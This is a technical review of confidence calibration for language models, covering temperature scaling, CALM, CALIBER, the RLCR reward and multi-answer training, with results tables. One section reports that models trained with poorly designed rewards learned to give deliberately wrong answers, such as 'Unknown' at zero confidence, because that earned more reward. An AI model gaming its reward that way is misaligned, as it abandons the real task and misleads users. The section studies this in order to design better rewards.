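1. Decide how much accuracy you are willing to lose before looking at any results. Jin and colleagues chose settings by the lowest ECE among those that kept more than 80% of the original accuracy. For a model with an accuracy of 66.8%, that rule allows a fall to 53.4%, which few users would accept. A limit of one percentage point is more reasonable for most purposes.
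2. Use enough validation questions to detect a loss of that size. With 1,000 questions and an accuracy of 65%, the standard error is 1.5 points, so a one-point loss would be invisible. It helps to compare answers question by question. If a checkpoint loses 35 right answers and gains 25, the net loss is one point, with a standard error of about 0.8.
3. Save checkpoints throughout training and plot the accuracy of each against its ECE. Include the original model. Then fit a temperature for every checkpoint, as Berta and colleagues recommend, and plot it again with the scaled confidences. Use separate questions to fit the temperature and to measure the result.
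4. Discard every checkpoint below the accuracy limit. Among the rest, choose by Brier score or log loss after scaling rather than by ECE.
5. Check accuracy on unrelated tasks. In the re-run, a form of label smoothing lowered Llama's in-domain accuracy by only 0.9 points, but its average on five other benchmarks fell by 14.1 points.
6. Compare the chosen checkpoint with the original model after temperature scaling, and test both on questions that played no part in the earlier steps.

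The Llama results from the re-run show how this comparison can change the choice of method. The original model with a fitted temperature had an accuracy of 66.8% and an ECE of 0.022. Label smoothing was worse on both measures, at 65.9% and 0.050. CFT was more accurate but less well calibrated, at 71.7% and 0.241. However, Jin and colleagues fitted a temperature only to the original model. Fitting one to the CFT model would have left its accuracy unchanged and might have removed most of its overconfidence, so these results don't establish a trade-off between accuracy and calibration.

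## Whether calibration carries over to other datasets

Developers can rarely calibrate a model on the exact questions its users will ask, so it matters how much of the improvement remains when the questions change. In the 2021 results, both objectives lowered ECE on MMLU, which was new to the model, but the temperature that suited the training datasets was too high for the main tests. More recent experiments involve larger changes, such as from general instructions to exam questions or from mathematics to trivia.

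### What can change between datasets

| What changes | Example | Main risk to calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Only the questions | Some MMLU questions to other MMLU questions | The model has memorised its training answers and is too confident on new ones |
| The subject | Science to law | What the model learned about its mistakes in one field may not apply in another |
| The difficulty | The easy part of ARC to the harder part | The model makes more mistakes at the same confidence |
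| The answer format | Printed options to free answers | A low score may reflect unusual wording instead of doubt, and guessing rarely succeeds |

A test is in-domain if only the questions are new, and out-of-domain if the subject, difficulty or format also changes. Many experiments change several of these at once, which makes it hard to tell which change caused a failure.

A temperature fitted on one dataset can leave a model overconfident on a harder one. Suppose a model answers four-option questions, and the score of its chosen option is always 5 higher than each of the others, which gives a confidence of 0.98. On the calibration questions it is right 80% of the time, and a temperature of 2 lowers its confidence to 0.80, so the top-answer ECE is zero. On a harder dataset the model is right only 50% of the time, but the score gaps are the same, so its confidence is still 0.80 and the ECE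 is 0.30. A temperature of 4.55 would correct this, but finding it requires labelled questions from the harder dataset.

A model that can tell easy questions from hard ones is more likely to stay calibrated when the mix of the two changes. Suppose a model gets 90% of easy questions and 40% of hard ones right. If 80% of the calibration questions are easy, its accuracy on them is 80%. If only 20% of the new questions are easy, its accuracy falls to 50%. If its confidence is 0.90 on easy questions and 0.40 on hard ones, its ECE is zero on both datasets. If its confidence is 0.80 on every question, its ECE is zero on the calibration dataset but 0.30 on the new one.

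A calibrated model stays calibrated on a new dataset exactly when its answers at each level of confidence are right as often there as on the calibration set. ECE on the calibration set can't be used to predict this, because it is zero for both versions of the model. AUROC provides some evidence, since it is 0.75 for the version that separates the questions and 0.5 for the other. But even the version that separates them can lose its calibration. If the hard questions in the new dataset were harder and it got only 20% of them right, its ECE would be 0.16.

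### CALM

In their 2026 paper, Jin and colleagues re-ran CFT mainly to test their own method, CALM. They argue that a temperature fitted on one dataset often fails on another because it is a single number and the model's weights stay fixed. A different model with similar accuracy might be easier to calibrate across datasets, so CALM trains the weights together with a large set of temperature-like parameters.

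Each token k in the vocabulary gets its own temperature T_k and its own shift b_k. If z_k is the token's raw output, its probability is

$$P(k \mid X) = \frac{e^{z_k/T_k + b_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T_j + b_j}}.$$

Ordinary temperature scaling is the special case of CALM in which all the temperatures are equal and all the shifts are zero. The Llama model used in the tests has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so CALM adds about 256,500 parameters, a temperature and a shift for each token. Unlike a single temperature, these parameters can change which answer the model ranks highest.

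Training has an inner goal and an outer one. The inner goal is to fit the weights to the training answers with the usual cross-entropy loss. The outer goal is to raise the entropy of the model's predictions on held-out questions:

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k.$$

Raising the entropy makes the model less certain. With four options, the entropy is 0.17 when one has a confidence of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each. It rises to 0.94 when the confidences are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and reaches its maximum of 1.39 when all four are equal.

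An exact solution would require retraining the model after every change to the temperatures and shifts, so CALM uses an approximation. Each round works as follows:

1. Train a copy of the model on 20 batches of answers, with the temperatures and shifts fixed.
2. Subtract the copy's training loss from the current model's. A large difference means that the current weights don't yet fit the answers well.
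3. Compute one gradient that raises entropy and another that reduces this difference.
4. Update the weights, temperatures and shifts in a combined direction. The gradient for fitting the answers gets extra weight only if raising entropy would not reduce the difference fast enough.

The outer objective doesn't use correct answers, so it should depend less on a particular dataset. But without them it can't determine the right level of confidence, because entropy is the same whether the model gets 80% or 50% of its answers right. Raising entropy helps an overconfident model up to a point, then makes it underconfident. CALM's final level of confidence depends on the training data and on settings such as the learning rates.

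### From general instructions to exam questions

For the main test, Jin and colleagues trained on Alpaca, a set of about 52,000 general instructions with responses, and tested on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, MedMCQA, OpenBookQA and ARC. This changes both the subject and the format. Each cell gives accuracy and then top-answer ECE:

| Model | Original | Temperature from Alpaca | CFT | CALM |
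|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Tulu 8B | 0.668, 0.178 | 0.668, 0.251 | 0.641, 0.171 | 0.645, 0.105 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.447, 0.058 | 0.447, 0.095 | 0.422, 0.175 | 0.450, 0.038 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.597, 0.112 | 0.597, 0.061 | 0.625, 0.181 | 0.590, 0.088 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.598, 0.335 | 0.598, 0.274 | 0.493, 0.204 | 0.516, 0.082 |

CALM lowered ECE on all four models. The transferred temperature made calibration worse on Llama and Vicuna, but did better than CALM on OLMo and cost no accuracy. (The text of the paper also credits CALM with the best class-wise ECE on OLMo, but in the paper's own table both the original model and the transferred temperature have lower values.)

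The temperatures from Alpaca were too low for every model, compared with those fitted on multiple-choice questions: 0.53 versus 2.18 for Llama, 0.85 versus 1.42 for Vicuna, 1.48 versus 1.98 for OLMo, and 2.00 versus 6.44 for Mistral. The values below 1 made Llama and Vicuna even more overconfident. The paper does not explain the low values, but it mentions multiple-choice questions made from Alpaca in which the right answer was always A and the wrong ones were trivial. If Jin and colleagues fitted the temperature on these questions, low values would be expected because the questions were so easy.

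In either case, this is a harsh test of temperature scaling, because a developer who expects multiple-choice questions could take the temperature from another multiple-choice dataset. *Sample Smart, Not Hard* (2025), which uses calibration to guide which tokens a model samples, found that calibrating on Alpaca worked almost as well as calibrating on data from the target task. It hypothesizes that calibration data may only need to match the task's format, not its subject.

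CALM improved calibration most on Mistral, reducing ECE from 0.335 to 0.082, but it also lowered accuracy most there, from 59.8% to 51.6%. Jin and colleagues also trained a version with one temperature and one shift for the whole vocabulary, which had an accuracy of 59.9% but an ECE of 0.314. Most of the improvement therefore depended on the separate parameters for each token, which can also change the answers. A temperature fitted on multiple-choice questions gave Mistral an ECE of 0.056 with no loss of accuracy, so when labelled questions in the right format are available, fitting a temperature works better and takes less compute.

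CALM also lowered average accuracy on five other benchmarks by 5.8 percentage points for Llama and 2.1 for Mistral, though it hardly changed accuracy for Vicuna and OLMo. Training took about two hours on one GPU, compared with less than a minute to fit a temperature.

### The choice of settings and the role of luck

For each model, Jin and colleagues tried 12 combinations of learning rates for CALM and kept the one with the lowest ECE among those that met their 80% accuracy rule.

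The paper names no separate set of questions for choosing the settings, and the ECEs listed beside the chosen settings are identical to the test results. If Jin and colleagues chose them using the test questions, the reported figures are too favourable, because the lowest of 12 noisy results is partly due to luck. The test would also be less out-of-domain than it appears, since labelled exam questions would have guided the choice.

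They then repeated the training three times with the chosen settings and different random seeds. The results were stable on Vicuna and OLMo, with average ECEs of 0.040 and 0.089 and a standard deviation of 0.002 for both. On Llama the average was 0.110 with a standard deviation of 0.085, so the original model's 0.178 was within one standard deviation of the average. On Mistral the average was 0.149 with a standard deviation of 0.121. This average is still far below the original model's 0.335, but the 0.082 in the main results came from a better than average run.

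### From one set of open questions to another

In another test, Jin and colleagues trained on PopQA and measured calibration on TriviaQA. Both have short free-form answers, so the format stays the same. They drew 20 answers per question, grouped those with the same meaning, and used the share in the chosen answer's group as the confidence. The ECEs were:

| Model | Original | CFT, best setting | Label smoothing | CALM |
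|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.051 | 0.075 | 0.917 | 0.049 |
| Vicuna | 0.142 | 0.122 | 1.000 | 0.111 |
| OLMo | 0.072 | 0.160 | 0.305 | 0.072 |
| Mistral | 0.074 | 0.087 | 0.363 | 0.037 |
| Average | 0.085 | 0.111 | 0.646 | 0.067 |

CALM had the lowest average ECE, but the improvement came from Vicuna and Mistral. The test used only 300 questions, so chance has a large effect. Even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 0.06 on average if its 300 answers fell evenly into ten bins. Most of the ECE values for the original models and CALM are close to that level.

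Label smoothing failed completely. An ECE of 1 on Vicuna is possible only if every answer was wrong and had a confidence of 1, so the model presumably produced the same useless output in every sample. For multiple-choice questions, Jin and colleagues set the correct answer's target to the accuracy of its confidence bin and divided the rest evenly, whereas Huang and colleagues used a fixed smoothing rate. If Jin and colleagues used the same rule here, a bin accuracy of 0.2 would put 80% of the target on wrong tokens, which could easily ruin a model that writes free text.

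The comparison doesn't include a transferred temperature. The paper describes training on each dataset and testing on the other, but it reports results for only one direction.

### Learning from graded answers

One can also train a model to judge whether its own answer is right, instead of changing the probabilities of the answers. Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) did this in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* with LLaMA-2 7B and 13B, Mistral 7B, and the chat versions of all three. They collected about 20,000 answers to questions from 16 datasets, graded each as right or wrong, and trained a small set of added weights to predict the grade. The confidence is the normalised probability of "yes", so the training objective is close to the softmax objective with "yes" and "no" as the candidate set. Training on about 1,000 graded answers worked nearly as well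 as training on all 20,000.

The learned confidence carried over well to new subjects. The training data contained almost no social science, yet confidence was about as reliable on MMLU's social science questions as on its other questions.

To change the format but not the subject matter, Kapoor and colleagues made a version of MMLU without the answer options, then trained models on one version and tested them on the other. These models did almost as well as models trained on the format used in the test, although transfer from multiple choice to free answers was harder than the reverse. Training only a small network on the model's fixed internal features takes less compute, but this method did not transfer well from multiple choice to free answers.

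The most demanding test was on 62 easy programming problems, because the training data contained no programming at all:

| Model | Problems solved | ECE: untrained | ECE: trained | AUROC: untrained | AUROC: trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 2 | 0.410 | 0.464 | 0.569 | 0.800 |
| Mistral 7B | 17 | 0.702 | 0.214 | 0.662 | 0.851 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 13 | 0.527 | 0.561 | 0.471 | 0.702 |

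AUROC rose for all three models, but ECE improved for only one, so training on other tasks helped the models rank their answers more than it helped them set the right level of confidence. The LLaMA-2 figures are weak evidence of better ranking, since that model's AUROC is based on only two correct solutions and could easily be luck.

Another experiment by Kapoor and colleagues suggests why transfer is only partial. They replaced the answers in the training data with wrong ones but kept the original grades, so the model could learn only which questions tend to cause mistakes, not how to check an answer. It did surprisingly well, though clearly worse than with the real answers. So part of the learned confidence reflects the kind of question, and that part is the least likely to apply to a new subject.

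GPT-3.5 Turbo graded the free-form answers. On five MMLU subjects, its estimate of a model's accuracy differed from the human estimate by 8.7 percentage points on average. An error of that size could change the ECE by a similar amount.

Later papers accept the main finding with qualifications. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) acknowledges that this approach produces confidence estimates that transfer better than those from prompting. But it criticizes earlier work for pairing each predictor with one model, and instead trains a single predictor on the right and wrong answers of many models. Kapoor and colleagues had already found that Mistral could sometimes predict a LLaMA-2 model's mistakes better than the LLaMA-2 model could.

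Results on larger changes of subject are mixed. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) trained predictors on a model's internal features and transferred them between factual recall, logic and mathematics. Calibration improved in some cases but not consistently, so the paper limits its claims to datasets that need similar reasoning. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) reports a more positive result. Its separate confidence predictor, trained on mathematical reasoning, outperformed a comparison method by more on factual questions than on mathematics.

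### From mathematics to science and trivia

*CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026), from the research group Cohere Labs, has a model state its confidence as a number before and after it reasons about a question. The paper argues that these two numbers need different training targets. Before reasoning, the model can only estimate how often it would solve the problem, so the target is its success rate over several attempts. After reasoning, it can assess a specific answer, so the target is 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If a model solves a problem in six of eight attempts, the first target is 0.75 for every attempt, while the second is 1 for the six correct attempts and 0 for the other two.

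Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for correct answers, for the required format, and for a small squared error in each confidence. The training set contained 30,000 maths problems with numerical answers. Finlay and colleagues trained one model with 7 billion parameters and another with 30 billion, and chose the checkpoint on maths questions alone. They tested it on three other datasets:

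- GPQA has difficult multiple-choice science questions, of which they used 198.
- TriviaQA has general knowledge questions, of which they used 1,000.
- SimpleQA has 4,326 short factual questions, and both models got only about 5% of them right.

The table includes DCPO-lite, a comparison method with a single confidence after the answer. Its target is the average of the two CALIBER targets. Accuracy and AUROC are for CALIBER:

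| Model and dataset | Accuracy | ECE: before training | ECE: DCPO-lite | ECE: CALIBER | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, maths | 0.780 | 0.208 | 0.059 | 0.028 | 0.806 |
| 7B, GPQA | 0.382 | 0.419 | 0.127 | 0.093 | 0.585 |
| 7B, TriviaQA | 0.630 | 0.276 | 0.141 | 0.082 | 0.809 |
| 7B, SimpleQA | 0.050 | 0.720 | 0.540 | 0.296 | 0.669 |
| 30B, maths | 0.817 | 0.137 | 0.027 | 0.022 | 0.797 |
| 30B, GPQA | 0.580 | 0.248 | 0.100 | 0.025 | 0.731 |
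| 30B, TriviaQA | 0.570 | 0.298 | 0.119 | 0.111 | 0.857 |
| 30B, SimpleQA | 0.049 | 0.887 | 0.374 | 0.399 | 0.673 |

Much of the improvement in calibration carried over to other datasets. CALIBER had the lowest ECE on GPQA and TriviaQA at both model sizes. Training with a reward for correct answers alone raised ECE on all four datasets, so the improvement came from the confidence rewards. The improvement from RLCR's Brier reward, which scores only the confidence after the answer, also carried over, but less well.

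On TriviaQA, ranking again carried over better than the level of confidence. The larger model's AUROC rose from 0.797 on maths to 0.857 on TriviaQA, while its ECE worsened from 0.022 to 0.111. However, the smaller model's AUROC fell to 0.585 on GPQA, so ranking doesn't always carry over either.

Staying calibrated is harder on SimpleQA because accuracy drops so much. A model that was right on about 80% of the maths problems has to lower its confidence to about 0.05. If both models were overconfident throughout, their average confidence on SimpleQA was about 0.35 for the smaller model and 0.45 for the larger, so both had lowered their confidence substantially but not nearly enough. A constant confidence of 0.05 would have had a Brier score of about 0.05, compared with 0.163 and 0.214 for the two CALIBER models, although no one could choose that constant without knowing the accuracy in advance.

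The AUROC on SimpleQA is also uncertain because so few answers were right. On the larger model, DCPO-lite had a slightly lower ECE than CALIBER but a lower AUROC (0.599 versus 0.673).

Finlay and colleagues also swapped the targets of the two confidences. For the smaller model, this barely changed ECE on maths (0.024 swapped, 0.028 normal), but raised it from 0.296 to 0.529 on SimpleQA. Calibration was also worse on GPQA and TriviaQA, so testing on maths alone would not have revealed the problem. The larger model was also worse calibrated outside maths with swapped targets, but its swapped version followed a different training schedule, so the swap may not account for the whole difference.

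The main comparison doesn't include a simple adjustment of the original model's stated confidences, such as a Platt sigmoid fitted on the maths problems, so we can't tell from it how much of the transfer required reinforcement learning.

### The softmax and margin objectives on current models

No published study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have trained a current chat or reasoning model with either of the 2021 objectives and measured its calibration on other datasets. Such a study may exist under another name, but the evidence for the two objectives still comes mainly from experiments with UnifiedQA, BART and GPT-2.

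CFT on answer letters is the nearest substitute for the softmax objective. When Xiao and colleagues tested it on the harder part of ARC, it had mixed results compared with temperature scaling. This was a small change of dataset, because the training data also contained four-option science questions. Jin and colleagues' CFT results on Alpaca are weaker evidence about the objective, because that training had no candidate set.

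Working with 12 newer models, Baldelli and colleagues found that training on random numbers from known distributions also produced more varied answers to requests such as naming a random city. Training can therefore change a model's probabilities on tasks quite unlike the training data. This is only indirect evidence that calibration carries over, because the tests did not measure whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy.

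For the margin objective, there isn't even a close substitute, and theory gives some reason for concern. After long training, a margin-trained model would resemble the model above with 0.80 confidence on everything, and its calibration would fail as soon as the difficulty changed.

### A protocol for testing transfer

A useful test would compare these versions of the same model:

| Version | Purpose |
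|---|---|
| Original model | Shows whether training helps at all |
| Original with a temperature from the training datasets | Shows whether fitting one number is enough |
| Extra likelihood training on the same questions | Separates the effect of the objective from that of more training |
| Softmax training and margin training | Tests the two objectives |
| Original with a temperature from the test dataset | Shows what labelled questions from the new dataset would achieve |

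The trained versions also need a transferred temperature of their own, reported alongside the results without one.

A test of whether calibration carries over should hold out whole datasets, not random questions from each, and none of them should share a source with the training data. The results are easier to interpret if only one thing changes at a time. For example, one can train on MMLU's science subjects and test on law, or keep the same questions and remove the answer options, as Kapoor and colleagues did. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) tests new domains separately from new tasks, such as comparing confidence between questions instead of stating it for one.

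Every setting, including the temperature, margin, learning rate and checkpoint, should depend only on the training datasets. *Towards Objective Fine-tuning* (2025) does this for temperature, fitting it on in-domain validation questions and applying it unchanged to MMLU and ARC-Easy. If labelled questions from the test dataset influence any setting, the result no longer measures calibration on unfamiliar data.

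Each dataset needs its own row in the results table, with accuracy, average confidence, ECE, Brier score and AUROC. Pooling the questions can hide errors, because overconfidence on one dataset can cancel out underconfidence on another. Comparing average confidence with accuracy also shows whether the model is overconfident or underconfident overall on a dataset, which ECE does not.

Several training runs with different seeds are necessary because CALM's results on Llama and Mistral varied so much. Test sets should have at least 1,000 questions where possible, because with 300, as in the TriviaQA test, chance alone can produce an ECE as large as the differences between methods.

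A method that passes these tests still needs to be checked on the questions users actually ask. Grading 50 answers is enough to detect a large calibration error. If half of them are correct, the standard error of the accuracy is about 7 percentage points, so an average confidence of 0.80 would be clearly too high. Fitting a new temperature reliably takes more labelled answers.

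## Training models that propose their own candidate answers

A reasoning model usually gets a question without answer options, works through it in writing and then gives an answer. The softmax and margin objectives can't directly train its confidence on such questions, because both compare the right answer's score with the scores of listed wrong answers.

Sampling answers from the model would produce a set of candidates, but "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" would count as three competing answers. When the model reasons before answering, Yaldiz and colleagues found that the reasoning usually determines the answer, so the answer's probability given that reasoning contains little information about the model's doubt. Summing the answer's probability over every possible line of reasoning would capture that doubt, but there are far too many to sum.

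Alternatively, the model can write its confidence as a number after its answer. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) uses a prompt with ten levels, from 0.1 for a guess to 1.0 for certainty. This approach needs no candidate set and works even when the user can't see token probabilities. But the number is ordinary text, so a stated 0.8 means an 80% chance of being correct only if the model is trained to use it that way.

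### A reward for accurate confidence

Reinforcement learning for reasoning usually gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model is right with probability p, its expected reward is p whatever confidence it states. A guess with a 20% chance of being right gets 0.2 on average, even if the model presents it as certain. Answering "I don't know" gets 0, so the model has a higher expected reward if it guesses whenever it has any chance of being right.

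RLCR, or reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, subtracts the squared error of the stated confidence q:

$$R = z - (q - z)^2,$$

where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer at a confidence of 0.9 earns 0.99, and a wrong one loses 0.81. The expected reward simplifies to

$$E[R] = p - \bigl[p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2\bigr] = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

| Stated confidence | Correctness only, right 20% of the time | RLCR, right 20% of the time | Correctness only, right 80% of the time | RLCR, right 80% of the time |
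|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | −0.32 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 1.0 | 0.20 | −0.60 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

The second term of the formula is zero only when the stated confidence equals the true chance of being right. The reward is then p², which grows with p, so the model gets the highest reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right. In theory, the calibration term therefore does not reduce accuracy.

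### Results on familiar and new datasets

*Beyond Binary Rewards* tests RLCR on Qwen2.5-7B, starting from the version with no instruction or preference training. The researchers trained one model on 15,000 maths problems and another on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from two passages. They removed neither, one or both of the relevant passages from the HotpotQA questions, so some could not be answered from the text. The table includes an alternative that takes more compute, a separate classifier that learns to predict whether the first model's answers are right. The results shown are for whichever of two such classifiers did better on new datasets.

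| Training data and method | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy on new datasets | ECE on new datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: untrained | 0.397 | 0.53 | 0.533 | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA: correctness only | 0.630 | 0.37 | 0.539 | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA: correctness, then classifier | 0.630 | 0.07 | 0.539 | 0.24 |
| HotpotQA: RLCR | 0.621 | 0.03 | 0.562 | 0.21 |
| Maths: untrained | 0.561 | 0.39 | 0.478 | 0.45 |
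| Maths: correctness only | 0.729 | 0.26 | 0.525 | 0.49 |
| Maths: correctness, then classifier | 0.729 | 0.10 | 0.525 | 0.27 |
| Maths: RLCR | 0.727 | 0.10 | 0.509 | 0.25 |

RLCR was almost as accurate in-domain as training for correctness alone and much better calibrated. On new datasets (six for the HotpotQA model, five for the maths model), its ECE was about half that of correctness-only training. RLCR's advantage over a separate classifier was small, but it needs only one model.

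The in-domain ECE of 0.03 is a modest result, because giving every answer a confidence of 0.62 would have produced an ECE of zero on HotpotQA. That constant would have had a Brier score of about 0.24, compared with 0.21 for RLCR and 0.37 for the model trained on correctness alone. Most of the improvement therefore came from lowering confidence overall, and less of it from distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, for which RLCR's AUROC was 0.69. On new datasets, an average ECE of 0.21 or 0.25 is too high to take the confidence numbers at face value.

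The model also writes an analysis of its uncertainty before stating a confidence, which could itself explain the gains. When the researchers left it out at test time, the ECE on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09, and responses shrank from 249 tokens to 113. The reward evidently matters far more than the prompt, since adding an analysis to the model trained for correctness lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

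A short warm-up on 500 written examples of uncertainty analysis improved the maths model's calibration further, to an ECE of 0.08 in-domain and 0.18 on new datasets. But accuracy on the new datasets dropped to 43.8%, below that of the untrained model.

### Rewards that pay for wrong answers

The log score is also a proper scoring rule, but using it in place of the squared error can give wrong answers a higher expected reward than real attempts. Suppose a right answer with stated confidence q receives 1 + ln q and a wrong one receives ln(1 − q). A model that is right 30% of the time and states 30% confidence receives −0.31 on average. An answer that is certain to be wrong, with a confidence near zero, receives about 0. The certainly wrong answer has the higher expected reward until the chance of being right reaches 65%.

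Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, tested whether models learn to exploit this. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with different pairs of rewards. On a version of HotpotQA with passages missing, its accuracy was:

| Method | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
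| Correctness only | 1 | 0 | 0.627 | 0.425 | 0.210 |
| Squared error only | −(1 − q)² | −q² | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Correctness and log score | 1 + ln q | ln(1 − q) | 0.202 | 0.062 | 0.020 |
| RLCR, penalty doubled | 1 − 2(1 − q)² | −2q² | 0.530 | 0.232 | 0.096 |
| RLCR | 1 − (1 − q)² | −q² | 0.632 | 0.418 | 0.203 |
| Hybrid | q | q + ln(1 − q) | 0.611 | 0.400 | 0.192 |

Training on squared error alone taught the model to give wrong answers with zero confidence, which is perfectly calibrated but not useful. Doubling RLCR's penalty means that when the model has less than a 50% chance of being right, it can expect more reward from a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence. As expected, accuracy fell most, in relative terms, on the hard questions. Some responses were just "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. With its original penalty, RLCR's accuracy stayed close to that of training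 for correctness.

A bad incentive doesn't always have this effect. On the BigMath dataset, the doubled penalty left accuracy on hard problems at about 32%, but on DeepMath-103K it reduced accuracy to almost zero at every difficulty. A sound incentive doesn't guarantee good training either. The hybrid reward never gives credit for failure, yet training with it produced only 33% accuracy on easy DeepMath problems, compared with 53% when training rewarded correctness alone.

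The hybrid reward also favours caution. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, stating a confidence of 0.9 instead of 0.7 lowers the expected reward by 0.13, while stating 0.5 lowers it by 0.05. Under RLCR, either error lowers it by 0.04. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, rewards that punish overstatement more heavily generally produced less overconfident models. Developers can use such rewards when a confident mistake would do more harm than unnecessary doubt.

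### Confidence stuck at a few values

A sound reward can still fail if the model hardly ever writes a low number. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled responses from three current models, including Qwen3-8B, and found a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of them. Reinforcement learning only learns from what the model samples. If π_i is the probability of writing confidence value i and u_i its expected reward, the gradient for that value's score is

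$$\pi_i\,(u_i - \bar{u}),$$

where ū is the average expected reward over all the values. Suppose an answer has a 40% chance of being right, and the model writes 0.9 in 99% of its responses and 0.4 in the other 1%. The squared errors average 0.49 and 0.24, so 0.4 is clearly better, but its gradient is only 0.0025. If the model wrote each number half the time, the gradient would be 0.0625, or 25 times as large.

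When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, ECE fell but AUROC did not rise. On a harder maths test, accuracy was 39.1% lower than on an easier one, but average confidence was only 9.7% lower. *Beyond Binary Rewards* reported a better result, with AUROC on HotpotQA rising from 0.54 to 0.69. The starting models may explain the difference, since Qwen3-8B had already been trained to reason and the model in the earlier experiment had not.

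To fix this, they add a round of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. For each question, they sample 50 responses and set each response's target halfway between the question's success rate and the response's own grade. If 30 of the 50 are right, the targets are 0.8 for the right responses and 0.3 for the wrong ones. They then train on equal numbers of responses at every target value, so that the model already uses the whole range when reinforcement learning starts. Across 16 tests, this lowered calibration error and raised AUROC with five reinforcement-learning methods.

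### Several answers, each with a confidence

A model that states one confidence per response can contradict itself across responses, for example by giving one answer 0.7 and then a rival answer 0.6. *Beyond Binary Rewards* reports that on new datasets, RLCR's confidences in different answers to the same question often added up to more than 1, though less so than after training for correctness.

Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, from the same MIT group, have the model write K different answers in one response, each with its own confidence. This recreates a candidate set, but one that the model proposes. In Multi-Answer RLCR, the reward is

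$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{K} z_i - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}(q_i - z_i)^2,$$

where z_i is 1 if answer i is among the accepted answers and 0 otherwise. With K = 1 it reduces to RLCR.

In one of the paper's examples, a patient has a fever and is coughing up blood. The model proposes tuberculosis at 0.40, pneumonia at 0.30 and bronchitis at 0.30. If only tuberculosis is on the accepted list, the squared errors are 0.36, 0.09 and 0.09, and the reward is 1 − 0.18 = 0.82. If pneumonia is accepted as well, its squared error rises to 0.49 and the reward is 2 − 0.31 = 1.69. If none is accepted, the reward is −0.11.

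Dividing the squared errors by K weakens the incentive to be calibrated. With K = 3, stating 0.9 confidence in an answer that has a 20% chance of being correct lowers the expected reward by 0.16, compared with 0.49 under RLCR.

### When the confidences should sum to one

If a question has exactly one right answer, at most one of the proposed answers can be right, so their confidences should add up to at most 1. The total should reach 1 only if the list is certain to contain the right answer. With confidences of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, the remaining 0.3 is the probability that the right answer is not on the list. Normalising the confidences makes them add up to 1, which leaves no probability for answers outside the list.

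If several answers can be right at once, the sum of their confidences is the expected number of right answers, which can be anything up to K. For example, three diagnoses at 0.8 each sum to 2.4, which is reasonable if many diagnoses would be accepted.

The chance that at least one answer is right also depends on the case. For confidences of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, it is 1.0 if the answers exclude each other. If they are independent, it is

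$$1 - (1-0.4)(1-0.3)(1-0.3) = 0.71.$$

Puri and colleagues use the sum for questions with one right answer and the product formula for the rest. The product formula assumes independence, which is a strong assumption for diagnoses because they often share symptoms.

### What training on answer sets achieved

The experiments used Qwen3-8B with K = 3 on three datasets. In DDXPlus, each question gives a patient's symptoms and history, and several diagnoses can be correct. Each HotpotQA question has one right answer, but with passages missing, there is often not enough information to find it. MBPP problems call for short programs, which can be correct in different ways. For comparison, Puri and colleagues sampled three separate responses from a model trained with ordinary RLCR. ECE was calculated using only the top answer to each question.

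| Dataset | Right answers per set: RLCR | Right answers per set: Multi-Answer | Top-answer accuracy: RLCR | Top-answer accuracy: Multi-Answer | ECE: RLCR | ECE: Multi-Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDXPlus | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| HotpotQA | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| MBPP | 0.89 | 1.38 | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.37 |

Multi-Answer training produced more correct answers on all three datasets and used between a third and a half as many tokens, since the model doesn't repeat its reasoning for each answer. However, its top-answer accuracy on DDXPlus was 12 points lower. That loss is probably acceptable to someone who needs a list of possible diagnoses, but not to someone who needs the single best one.

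The gain on MBPP is large partly because the baseline is weak. The model trained with single-answer RLCR scored 0.27, while the same model without any training scored 0.37 when asked for three programs. The confidences were also still far too high or too low, with an ECE of 0.37 at an accuracy of 0.48.

On HotpotQA, confidence in the top answer was much worse calibrated than with single-answer training. Puri and colleagues attribute this to the model's tendency to make its confidences add up to 1, even though the list contained the right answer for fewer than 30% of the questions. That can't be the whole explanation, because if the sum had always been 1, the calibration error for whole sets would have been at least 0.70, and they report 0.44. The sums must often have been below 1 but still too high.

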